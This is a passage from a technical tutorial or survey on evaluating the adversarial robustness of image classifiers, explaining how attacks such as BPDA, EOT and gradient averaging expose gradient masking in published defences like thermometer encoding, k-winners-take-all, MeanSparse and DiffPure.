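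Matching the logits at x′ doesn't control how they respond to noise, which is probably why the detector still caught some images. Tramèr and colleagues then averaged the logit-matching loss over random noise. The classifier was still wrong every time, and the detection rate fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector rejects clean images. Roth and colleagues had also averaged over noise, but this wasn't enough because their loss rewarded excessive confidence.

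Logit matching is useful against any detector that uses only the logits, because such a detector can't distinguish inputs with identical logits. If the detector uses an earlier layer, an attacker can match that layer in the same way. However, earlier work had found that on adversarially trained networks, small changes to an image can't easily reproduce the logits of another class. Tramèr and colleagues expected that logit matching would probably fail if Roth and colleagues' detector were added to such a network, but left the question open.

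### When a sum of losses gets in the way

Another detector by Hu and colleagues checks each image in two ways. The model's output must stay stable under random noise, and PGD must be able to fool the model within a certain number of steps. The second check catches images on which the model is too confident. To attack their own defence, Hu and colleagues added up four losses, one for the wrong label and three for passing the checks.

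Tramèr and colleagues doubted that PGD could improve all four losses at once. The sum had no separate weights for the three detector losses, so the loss for the wrong label could easily outweigh them. An attack can then increase the total while the image still fails a check, which is the same inconsistency as before but harder to see.

They dropped the combined loss. They used ordinary PGD to generate a high-confidence adversarial image, then searched along the straight line between it and the original. If an image on the line was stable under noise but too far from the decision boundary, they moved towards the original. If it was close enough to the boundary but unstable, they moved back. When an image failed both checks, they started again with a new adversarial image. This reduced accuracy to 0% on CIFAR-10 and below 1% on ImageNet, and the detector caught none of the images. The search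 uses the defence's actual checks, so the attacker doesn't have to turn them into a smooth loss.

### When to copy the training loss

An attacker can reuse the code for a defence's training loss, which makes sense when the same quantity also decides the label, as the distances to class centres do in the Max-Mahalanobis defence. Even then, the attack has to use the distance to a wrong centre, because maximising the training loss only moves the features away from the true centre. Suppose the features are a single number, with the true class's centre at 0 and a wrong class's centre at 10. Moving the features from 1 to −6 increases the distance from the true centre from 1 to 6, so the training loss rises sharply. But the wrong centre is now 16 away, so the model still predicts the true class.

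Other training losses contain parts that do nothing in an attack. GAIRAT weights each image's loss relative to the rest of the training set. An attack works on one image at a time, and multiplying that image's loss by a fixed positive weight leaves the sign of every gradient entry unchanged, so PGD would take the same steps. Smoothed labels and the KL term of TRADES also affect only how the network learns. The trained network's prediction is the class with the highest logit, so the attack should compare logits.

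A standard attack is sometimes enough to break a defence with an unusual training objective. On Pang and colleagues' ensemble, which is trained with a special loss to make its networks disagree, longer runs of standard PGD removed most of the reported accuracy. It therefore makes sense to try a well-tuned standard attack with a margin or DLR loss first. If the defence adds a detector or another way to reject images, those losses cover only part of the decision, and the evaluator needs a loss or a search that covers the rest.

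An attack that maximises a copy of the defence's training loss can still be worth running as an extra attack, since any misclassification it causes within ε counts against the defence. Its failures are weak evidence of robustness, because the network was trained to keep that loss low.

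## How is an attack adapted to a defence's architecture?

Some defences use the model's architecture to block gradients. If a network rounds its inputs or discards part of each layer's output, PGD may have no gradient to follow. A better attack loss doesn't help, so the attacker has to repair or replace the gradient. Athalye and colleagues described the basic methods for doing this in 2018, and most later attacks on such models build on them.

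### Obfuscated gradients

Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when it follows directly from a defence's design rather than being learned in training. Of the three types, shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence contains a step that is numerically unstable or has no useful derivative, such as rounding. Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence makes random choices. Vanishing or exploding gradients become extremely small or large over a very long computation.

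"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. The papers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a proof. Seven of the defences relied on obfuscated gradients, and the new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially.

| Method | How it works | Obfuscated gradients | Dataset | Accuracy under the new attack |
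|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compresses the image or rebuilds it from patches | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects attacks from distances between images inside the network | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Drops random parts of each layer | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
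| Random resizing and padding | Changes the image's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Cleans the image with a generative model | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on PGD images | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Also trains on attacks made for an earlier network | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

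The CIFAR-10 attacks used ε = 0.031, except the attack on cascade adversarial training, which used ε = 0.015. The study excluded only papers that offered proofs or claimed no white-box robustness, so its count of seven out of nine is fair evidence of how common the problem was at the time.

### Running the real defence forwards and a substitute backwards

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) is their answer to shattered gradients. It uses the real defence to compute the model's answer and a smooth substitute to compute the gradient. Suppose a defence applies a function g to the image and then classifies the result with an ordinary network f. Each step of the attack works as follows:

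1. Run the real defence on the current image, including g.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss backwards through f, as far as the output of g.
3. Pass that gradient back through a smooth function that resembles g.
4. Take an ordinary PGD step, then test the new image on the real defence.

When g changes the image only a little, the substitute can be the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and has a slope of 1. The gradient then passes straight through:

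$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x))\big)\approx\nabla_u L\big(f(u)\big)\Big|_{u=g(x)}$$

Rounding is the simplest case. In the earlier two-pixel example, the true class led by m = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.47, the image was (0.50, 0.50), ε was 0.03 and the step size was 0.01. If a defence rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.05 before classifying, the true gradient is zero and PGD never changes the image. If the attack instead treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass, the gradient of m is (2, −1), as it was without rounding, and each step lowers x₁ and raises x₂.

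| Step | Image | After rounding | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.50, 0.50) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.03 |
| 1 | (0.49, 0.51) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.03 |
| 2 | (0.48, 0.52) | (0.50, 0.50) | 0.03 |
| 3 | (0.47, 0.53) | (0.45, 0.55) | −0.12 |

The first two steps seem to have no effect. The third moves both pixels past a rounding threshold, and the model makes an error. Rounding even helps the attacker here, because it enlarges the change in each pixel from 0.03 to 0.05. Without rounding, m would be −0.06 at the same point.

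Athalye and colleagues used the identity as the substitute against JPEG compression and against a defence that stores colours with fewer bits. Thermometer encoding needs a different substitute because its output isn't an image. With ten levels, it turns the colour value 0.66 into 1111110000, where each 1 marks a threshold the value exceeds. The substitute replaces each 1 with the distance above its threshold, giving 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, followed by four zeros. These distances change smoothly with the colour value, so they have a usable gradient.

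The encoding's developers had measured 50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with their own white-box attack, and BPDA reduced this to 0%. With adversarial training added, they had reported 80%, which BPDA reduced to 30%, well below what adversarial training achieves without the encoding. The network had trained against the developers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one. Their own results had suggested that this attack was weak, because images made to fool a separate network lowered accuracy to 67%, compared with 80% under the white-box attack.

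BPDA uses the substitute only on the backward pass. Using it on the forward pass too would give the later layers values that the real defence would never produce, so the attacker would be optimising against a different model. When Athalye and colleagues used the substitute in both directions, the attack on PixelDefend failed completely and the attack on thermometer encoding became many times less effective. Even with the real forward pass, each gradient is only approximate, so BPDA often needs more steps than ordinary PGD.

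### When the substitute is a poor one

The identity function is a poor substitute for a component that changes its input a lot. Errors can also build up if the attacker has to replace a component in every layer.

A component can have a gradient that points the wrong way. The local intrinsic dimensionality detector measures how far an image is from its nearest neighbours inside the network. Its gradient accounts only for the current neighbours, but the neighbours change as the image moves. When the detector's developers added its score to their attack loss, the attack never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made images that the classifier mislabelled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of them, compared with 98% of unaltered images.

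A substitute can also be worse than the true gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) attacked defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. It tried the true gradient, the gradient of the identity function and that of a separate network trained to imitate the compression. Against one of the more robust defences, the true gradient was the best or a close second. At ε = 16/255, the imitation network sometimes did better, perhaps because images altered this much were unlike those the compressor was built for. It therefore makes sense to try several gradients and keep any adversarial example that succeeds.

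Sometimes the attacker doesn't need derivatives. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an ordinary network that rounds its final logits extremely finely. The rounding makes the gradient zero, but the attacker can still find which way the loss rises by comparing the outputs at two nearby points that are far enough apart for the rounded values to differ.

### k-winners-take-all

In Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, the developers set out to destroy the gradient on purpose. This is the defence mentioned earlier that passes on only the strongest signals in each layer. Most networks use an activation function called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones alone. The defence replaces it with

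$$\phi_k(y)_j=\begin{cases}y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where y is the whole output of a layer. The sparsity ratio γ sets k as a share of the layer's size, so γ = 0.1 keeps the largest tenth of the values.

An attacker runs into trouble when two values near the cut-off swap places. The made-up example below has four values and k = 2. A unit in the next layer multiplies them by 1, 3, −3 and 0 and adds the results.

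| Layer output | Values kept | Next unit with k-winners-take-all | Next unit with ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90, 0.52, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.52 | 2.46 | 0.96 |
| 0.90, 0.50, 0.51, 0.10 | 0.90, 0.51 | −0.63 | 0.87 |

No value in the layer has changed by more than 0.02, but the next unit has jumped by more than 3. The jump can alter which values survive in later layers. Xiao and colleagues proved that, in a layer with random weights, a smaller change to the input is enough to alter which values survive as the layer gets wider. They also argued that BPDA would fail, because they knew of no smooth substitute for the activation, and any substitute would have to be used in every layer, so its errors would accumulate quickly.

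Tramèr and colleagues attacked two of the released CIFAR-10 networks, both ResNet-18s with γ = 0.1. They first ran PGD for 400 steps, compared with 40 in the original evaluation. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction and found that changing the input by 0.1% or less was enough to move the loss from one plateau to another. A gradient gives information only about the plateau where it is computed, and PGD's steps are much longer than a plateau.

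Their attack estimates the average gradient over a whole neighbourhood. At each step, they drew random perturbations δ from a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 8/255, used each one with both signs, and computed

$$\hat g(x)=\frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=1}^{M/2}\Big[\nabla_x L(x+\delta_j)+\nabla_x L(x-\delta_j)\Big],\qquad M=20{,}000$$

Averaging largely cancels the jumps and leaves the overall direction in which the loss rises. After 100 steps, accuracy fell from the reported 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% to 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. The attack needs about two million samples per image and uses far more computation than AutoAttack.

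Averaging slopes may not always be enough. If the loss rises like a staircase, every step is flat, so the average slope is zero even though the loss increases from one step to the next. Comparing loss values at separate points would show the increase. Tramèr and colleagues had expected to need an attack that makes this comparison over a wider area.

*Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues, 2022) made gradient averaging into a general addition to PGD. At each step, the modified attack averages the gradients at several random points near the current image. Expectation over transformation (EOT), the usual method for randomised defences, averages over the model's random choices at a single point, so it has no effect on a deterministic model. On the paper's own k-winners-take-all network for CIFAR-10, averaging lowered accuracy under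 100-step PGD from 48.2% to 30.7%, still far above 0.16%. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but a smoothed attack can still greatly overestimate robust accuracy.

The earlier figures for this defence, 18.50% under AutoAttack and 7.40% with more runs of Square Attack, come from RobustBench and are for a third network, a DenseNet-121. The gap between 7.40% and 0.16% may be due to the different network as much as the different attack. Nobody appears to have run the 20,000-sample attack on the DenseNet.

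Plain adversarial training keeps more than 40% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, so adding k-winners-take-all made the trained network much less robust. Thermometer encoding had the same effect. Both components also hampered the attack that generated the training images, so the network had little chance to learn from strong adversarial examples.

### Error-correcting codes and numerical instability

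A component can also hide the gradient by accident, as in the ensemble defence by Verma and Swami discussed earlier. The defence gives each class a codeword, a row of zeros and ones, and trains a separate network to predict each digit. For example, the codeword for *cat* might be 1011 and the codeword for *truck* 0110. If the four networks output 0.9, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.7, the nearest codeword is *cat*'s. Each network learns a different task, so Verma and Swami hoped that an image that fools one of them wouldn't fool many others.

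Each network produces a raw score z, which a sigmoid function squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

$$s(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The code then took the logarithm of the result. Mathematically, the slope of log s(z) is 1 − s(z), which is close to 1 when z is very negative. But the computer calculates it by multiplying the slope of the logarithm, 1/s, by the slope of the sigmoid, s(1 − s). At z = −110, 32-bit arithmetic rounds s to zero, so the first factor becomes infinite, the second becomes zero, and their product is undefined. At z = 20, s rounds to exactly 1 and the computed slope is zero, although the true slope is a small positive number that PGD's sign step could have used.

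Tramèr and colleagues achieved most of the fall from 57% to below 5% by removing the sigmoids and the first logarithm and using a margin loss. They didn't have to substitute anything for the removed functions because these did nothing useful for the attacker. They compare the functions to computing log(exp(y)), which should return y but can ruin its gradient.

Attacks can fail for numerical reasons even when a network has no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found zero gradients in ordinary two-class networks trained on voting data. After training, the networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and the other exactly 0. The attack worked again with a version of the DLR loss modified for two classes, since the usual form needs at least three.

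The strongly masked networks in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* added only a differentiable convolutional front end with a skip connection, a path that lets the input bypass some of the layers. They therefore had no such function to remove.

### CrossMax

The 2024 defence *ensemble everything everywhere*, by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, adds noise to copies of the image at several resolutions. It also reads class scores from several layers of one network, and combines them with an operation called CrossMax:

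1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, return the third-highest value across the layers.

The final score for a class therefore depends on very few layers at a time, and which layers those are can change with the image. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* that CrossMax masks gradients. They replaced it with a plain average, attacked the modified model and tested the resulting images on the real defence. The table gives accuracy on 100 test images at ε = 8/255, and each row after the second adds to the one above.

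| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| 500 steps of PGD on the real defence | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| CrossMax replaced by an average | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over the defence's noise | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average of the same layers' scores made the largest difference on CIFAR-10. The attackers used this substitute in both the forward and backward passes, which had worked badly for Athalye and colleagues. It probably worked here because the average produces predictions close to those of the real defence. If a substitute changes the predictions a lot, images that fool it may not fool the original.

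An earlier test could have revealed the problem. When Zhang and colleagues planted adversarial examples using Zimmermann and colleagues' method, the attack originally used to evaluate the defence found only 60% of them, below the 95% needed to pass.

Fort found a bug in the first version of the adaptive attack. The attack ran in several stages and measured ε from the previous stage's result instead of from the original image, so the changes could be ten times as large as allowed. Zhang and colleagues now save the attacked images and check them with a separate program that contains only the original defence and data. This kind of check is more important for attacks with more stages.

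### MeanSparse

Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, add a small operation to a network that has already been through adversarial training. They first measure the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each channel, a group of values within a layer, over the training images. Before each activation function, the operation then replaces values close to the mean with the mean itself:

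$$a_{\text{out}}=\begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a_{\text{in}}-\mu|\le\alpha\sigma\\ a_{\text{in}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If μ is 0.2, σ is 1 and α is 0.25, every value from −0.05 to 0.45 becomes 0.2, and a value of 0.50 stays the same. Amini and colleagues reason that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them.

They also acknowledge that the operation masks gradients, because its slope is zero for every value it replaces and many values lie near the mean. They tried several settings of α and chose the one with the highest accuracy under attack among those that left ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. If the attack follows true gradients, this procedure can also favour a setting because it hides more of those gradients.

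They made two checks on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, both at ε = 8/255. MeanSparse with α = 0.2 raised accuracy under Square Attack from 57.37% to 60.30%, which they took as a sign of real robustness because that attack doesn't use gradients. But Square Attack was much weaker than APGD on this network, which had 49.12% accuracy under APGD without MeanSparse. MeanSparse can also hamper attacks that don't use gradients, because changes that stay within the blocked range don't affect the loss.

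Their second check was an adaptive attack that maximised cross-entropy minus a penalty for disturbing any value that MeanSparse had replaced on the clean image. With α = 0.2, this lowered accuracy from 53.89% under ordinary PGD to 53.56%, still two points above the unmodified network's 51.56%. The attack uses the exact location and settings of every MeanSparse operation, but it still backpropagates cross-entropy through the real operations, so the blocked values contribute nothing to the gradients. The penalty also discourages moving those values, though a strong attack may need to push some of them out of the blocked range, where they take effect.

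BPDA lets the attack do this. The identity is a natural substitute on the backward pass because the operation never changes a value by more than ασ, whereas k-winners-take-all can set large values to zero. With this substitute, the attacker can keep pushing a blocked value until it leaves the range, as in the rounding example. RobustBench lists results from both versions of APGD combined with BPDA.

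| Base network | Unmodified, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, APGD and BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |

Changing one line in the gradient computation reversed the published result. Both modified networks now have lower robust accuracy than the networks they started from, the first by 0.61 points and the second by 2.13, so MeanSparse seems to have added no robustness to either.

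### Defences from 2026

Some architectural changes require less adaptation of the attack. Yu and colleagues varied the curvature of smooth activation functions and found the best robust accuracy when the largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. They tested only with AutoAttack, which seems reasonable because these functions have usable gradients everywhere, although very sharp curves can come close to a jump. They trained each setting only once, so small differences between settings mean little.

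*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* proposes a classifier with a discontinuity. An ordinary final layer first predicts an initial label for each image in a batch. The defence averages the internal features of images with the same initial label, mixes these averages with stored class averages from training, and assigns each image to the nearest mixed average. When a small change to an image flips its initial label, the averages change abruptly.

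The paper explains that BPDA alone may fail here because the gradient from a smooth version of the guess no longer applies if the next step flips the real guess. The evaluation therefore attacks two stand-ins for the defence: the ordinary final layer alone, and a version of the whole defence in which probabilities replace the hard guess. It tries the resulting images on the real defence, also runs Square Attack on that defence, and reports the lowest accuracy found. Attacking the first stand-in had already exposed a weakness in an early version of the defence, which relied only on averages from the current batch.

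Adding the final version to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues raised its measured CIFAR-10 accuracy from 74.1% to 76.4%. The measured accuracy of three other CIFAR-10 networks rose by 1.6 to 5.6 points.

This is a more serious test than most new defences get, but it leaves room for doubt. Both stand-ins replace part of the defence on the forward pass, which made attacks weaker in the 2018 study. The listed protocol includes neither BPDA with the defence's true forward pass nor gradients averaged over nearby points. An image's label can also depend on the other images in its batch, so an attacker who controls several of them may have attacks that testing one image at a time would miss. The gain of 2.3 points could disappear, as MeanSparse's did on the same base network, so the missing attacks are worth running before anyone relies on it.

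## How are defences that act at test time attacked?

Some defences do extra computation each time the model classifies an image, such as adding random noise, cleaning the image with a second network, or running a short optimisation that adjusts the image or the model. RobustBench excludes models that make random choices or optimise at test time, partly because their gradients are noisy or take a lot of computation.

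### Averaging over random choices

The usual answer to randomness is expectation over transformation (EOT). Write f_r for the model when its random choices come out as r. The attacker wants a change that works for most values of r, so the attack maximises the average loss. The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, which gives

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(f_r(x),y)\big]=\mathbb{E}_r\big[\nabla_x L(f_r(x),y)\big]\approx\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x L(f_{r_i}(x),y)$$

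where r₁ … rₙ are independent draws. The attacker takes an ordinary PGD step along this average, then makes new draws for the next step.

Suppose the true average gradient for one colour value is 0.2, and single draws follow a bell curve around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw has the right sign only 58% of the time, compared with 81% for the average of 20 draws and 98% for the average of 100. Averaging therefore makes PGD's sign step much more reliable, but 100 draws take 100 times as much computation as one.

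A white-box attacker knows how the defence makes its random choices but can't predict the next one, so the evaluator has to measure how often each altered image fools the model.

### Mixup Inference: average the gradients, not the perturbations

Mixup Inference, a defence by Pang and colleagues, blends each image with randomly chosen others before classifying it:

$$\tilde{x}_k=0.6\,x+0.4\,s_k$$

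In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each s_k is an image that the model assigns to a different class. The defence makes 15 blends and averages their logits. Blending shrinks any perturbation to 60% of its size, and Pang and colleagues hoped the large shift towards another image would also disrupt the perturbation's effect.

They added the defence to a CIFAR-10 network that had 42.5% robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. Accuracy rose to 63.4% under an attack that ignored the blending, and to about 57% under their own adaptive attack. Tramèr and colleagues took the small difference between the two as a warning, because an attack that accounts for the defence should do much better than one that ignores it.

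The code ran PGD several times on each image and averaged the finished perturbations, which weakened the attack. If four runs change a colour value by +8, +8, −8 and −8 steps, the average change is zero. If three of the four agree, the average is only 4, half of what ε allows. Each run had also followed unreliable gradients, and averaging several failed perturbations is unlikely to produce a successful one. Averaging the gradients instead sets the direction before the attack takes a full step.

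Tramèr and colleagues computed gradients through the blending and chose new images to blend at every step. The defence averages 15 sets of logits, so its gradient is already an average over 15 draws and they didn't need to add EOT. Fifty PGD steps of size 1/255 reduced accuracy to 43.9%, only 1.4 points above the network without the defence. They expected more steps or restarts to lower accuracy further but didn't run them because the defence is slow.

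### ME-Net

ME-Net, by Yang and colleagues, deletes a large share of an image's pixels at random and fills the gaps with a matrix-estimation method. The classifier trains on images processed the same way. Yang and colleagues attacked the defence with BPDA, treating this process as the identity on the backward pass. They restarted the attack several times but didn't average gradients within a run, so each step used the gradient from a single random mask.

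Tramèr and colleagues obtained two CIFAR-10 networks from the developers and tested them at ε = 8/255. They repeated the original attack, then added EOT with 40 random masks per step.

| Network | BPDA | BPDA and EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 35% | 15% |
| Adversarial training | 50% | 32% |

Adversarial training alone gives the same kind of network more than 40% robust accuracy, so adding ME-Net made the network less robust. As with thermometer encoding, the attack used during training, here BPDA without EOT, was probably too weak.

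They then looked into why the standard network still had 15% accuracy. The reconstruction method left the gaps almost unfilled, so the identity function was a poorer substitute than it had seemed. But using the exact gradient for the random deletion, and BPDA only for the reconstruction, made the attack slightly weaker. When they removed the preprocessing and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged images seems to have made the classifier slightly robust, so a better attack on the full defence might not lower the accuracy much further.

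Croce and Hein also tested ME-Net on 1,000 images, averaging 20 gradients at each step. The two APGD attacks together left 18.2% accuracy for standard training and 26.3% for adversarial training. The first figure is higher than Tramèr and colleagues' result and the second is lower, but these differences could come from the networks as easily as from the attacks, because the two evaluations may not have used the same networks. Croce and Hein list published accuracies of 40.8% and 52.8%, while Tramèr and colleagues measured 35% and 50% when they repeated the original attack. Both evaluations found far less robustness than ME-Net's developers had.

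### Nine defences that optimise at test time

Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine defences that run an iterative procedure for each prediction. Most change the image before passing it to a fixed classifier, and the others change values inside the classifier. The table gives CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255, except for the defence by Chen and colleagues, where ε is 2/255. The last column gives the robust accuracy of the same classifier without the defence.

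| Defence | What it does for each prediction | Best attack | Earlier figure | New figure | Base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kang | Passes features through a differential equation | APGD on the base model | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Wu | Changes the image to raise the loss for all classes | APGD, BPDA and EOT on a shortened copy | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Alfarra | Changes the image to raise confidence in the first answer | RayS, which sees only labels | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
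| Hwang | Changes the image until a detector rates it clean | APGD, BPDA | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Mao | Changes the image to suit a separate training task | APGD, BPDA, EOT | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Yoon | Adds noise, then removes it with a generative model | APGD, EOT | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
| Qian | Takes one step towards what a detector rates clean | APGD | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Chen | Corrects values inside the network | APGD, BPDA | 34.5% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
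| Shi | Changes the image to make predictions consistent | APGD, BPDA | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

Five of the nine defences started from a robust base model. Four of them lowered the base model's accuracy and one left it unchanged. Some of the losses are small enough to ignore. On two other base models, the defence by Wu and colleagues scored within 0.2 points of the model alone, so it seems to have no effect. The defence by Hwang and colleagues lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, which is harder to dismiss.

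The other four defences added some robustness to base models that had little or none, but their final accuracies are all well below what ordinary adversarial training achieves. All nine defences also slowed prediction, which took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the base model.

The best attack differed between defences, but researchers had made the same mistake in several of the original evaluations. They ran AutoAttack on the base model and tested the resulting images on the full defence. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to fool the model, so most of the images it returned for a robust base model were unaltered. The defence by Kang and colleagues had a robust accuracy of 60.9% under this procedure, and 52.2% on images that APGD had altered to raise the base model's loss as far as possible, whether or not they fooled the base model.

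The defence by Alfarra and colleagues takes the classifier's first answer and changes the image to make the classifier more confident in it. Apart from rare numerical errors, the answer stays the same, so the defence can't correct a mistake. It only flattens the scores that some attacks rely on. Under RayS, which uses only the predicted label, robust accuracy was 66.6% with and without the defence. Adversarial images made by running APGD on the base model reduced both figures to 63.7%.

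Developers had also used BPDA where they didn't need it. Yoon and colleagues treated their purifier as the identity function when computing gradients, although it consists only of ordinary network passes with usable gradients. Ten APGD steps through the real purifier, each averaging 200 gradients, cut accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%.

When the true gradient was impractical to compute, simple approximations were often good enough. Chen and colleagues had argued that an adaptive attack on their defence was infeasible because its optimisation was too difficult to differentiate. Croce and colleagues let the defence finish its corrections, held them fixed, and computed the gradient of the final pass only. On their own copy of the defence, this reduced accuracy from 34.5% under the original attack to 9.5% with the same 20 PGD steps and to 5.6% with APGD. Croce and colleagues attacked the defence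 by Shi and colleagues by averaging the gradients at all the intermediate images that the purifier produced on the way to its final one, so that the whole path moved towards an error.

They advise evaluators to compare a defence with its base model under attacks that use only scores or labels, and to test the defence on adversarial images made against the base model before attacking the full defence. If the defence makes random choices, the evaluator can use EOT or fix the random seed to see how much of the apparent robustness comes from randomness. For the defence by Mao and colleagues, fixing the seed lowered accuracy only from 58.4% to 56.4%.

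### Diffusion purification

The most prominent test-time defences since 2022 use diffusion models, which generate images by starting from random noise and removing it a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed DiffPure, which first adds noise to the image:

$$x(t^*)=\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;\eta$$

Here η is random noise from a normal distribution, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the amount of noise, t*, grows. A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should mask the attacker's small changes but leave the picture's content recognisable.

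A common setting is 100 of the diffusion model's 1,000 noise steps. With the usual noise schedule, α is then about 0.90. If colour values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, or about 41 of the 255 colour steps, which is five times the size of an attack at ε = 8/255.

Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise makes the distributions of clean and attacked images steadily more alike, but not how alike they are at the noise level DiffPure uses. A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one by the size of the perturbation plus terms that grow with the noise. The bound is therefore smallest when DiffPure adds no noise, and it can't show that purification removes the perturbation. The evidence for DiffPure was experimental. Its published accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack was 70.64%, higher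 than that of adversarially trained networks at the time.

### Why exact gradients are costly

The denoising network runs dozens of times for each prediction. The ordinary way to compute a gradient stores the intermediate values from every run, so memory use grows in proportion to the number of runs. Lee and Kim could fit only 20 runs on a graphics processor with 40 GB of memory.

Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which treats denoising as a differential equation and solves a second equation to recover the gradient. It needs no stored values, so memory use stays constant. The gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's errors stay small, and they can add up.

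Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reduced the computation needed to attack by shortening the denoising process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they computed ordinary gradients through the shortened process and tested the resulting images on the full defence. Their figures for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 are below. PGD ran for 200 steps, with 20 gradients averaged at each step.

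| Attack | How it gets the gradient | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| BPDA | Treats purification as the identity | 81.45% |
| PGD and EOT | Adjoint method | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack | Shortened process | 63.60% |
| PGD and EOT | Shortened process | 46.84% |

The better gradient lowered accuracy under PGD by 27.5 points. BPDA was the weakest attack in the table, although several developers of purification defences had treated it as the strongest available. The accuracy of GDMP, a related defence, fell from 75.59% under BPDA to 24.06% under PGD with the shortened process.

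GDMP guides the denoising so that the result stays close to the input image. When Lee and Kim removed this guidance, accuracy under their attack rose to 38.44%. When they used a different similarity measure for the guidance, accuracy under attack fell to 6.88%, while accuracy on clean images rose to 93.75%. This makes sense because a purifier that keeps its output close to an attacked image also preserves the attack. Accuracy under BPDA was about 75% in all three cases, so BPDA did not reveal the effect.

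They also put the purifier in front of adversarially trained classifiers. One of these classifiers had 69.03% robust accuracy on its own, 58.24% when the purifier added 100 steps of noise, and 52.97% when it added 200. As in the 2022 study, the test-time defence weakened a robust classifier.

Later attacks lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy further. For DiffPure with a larger classifier, the original paper reported 71.29%, and Lee and Kim measured 51.13%. *ADBM* (2024) attacked the same version using full gradients and reduced its accuracy to 45.83%.

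### Faults in the gradient code

An attacker can compute exact gradients with less memory by saving only the image after each denoising step. The computer then works backwards through the steps, rerunning each one to recover the other values it needs. This technique, called checkpointing, takes more computing time. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) examined earlier attacks that used checkpointing and found faults in all the implementations.

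One small fault came from a widely used software library that rounded the time of each denoising step, so a step rerun during the backward pass could differ slightly from the original. Most attacks also averaged too few gradients, because the standard code purified the random copies one after another. Kassis and colleagues purified them in parallel and could use up to 128 copies per attack step on CIFAR-10.

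The most serious fault was that earlier code left the guidance out of the gradient when attacking guided defences. Some recent guided defences start from pure noise and use the input image only as a guide, so the attacker can influence the result only through the guidance. Leaving it out gave the attack no useful gradient, so such a defence could appear robust.

With these faults fixed, Kassis and colleagues found AutoAttack much more effective than earlier evaluations had. Lee and Kim's advice to prefer PGD with EOT may therefore have depended partly on their approximate gradients.

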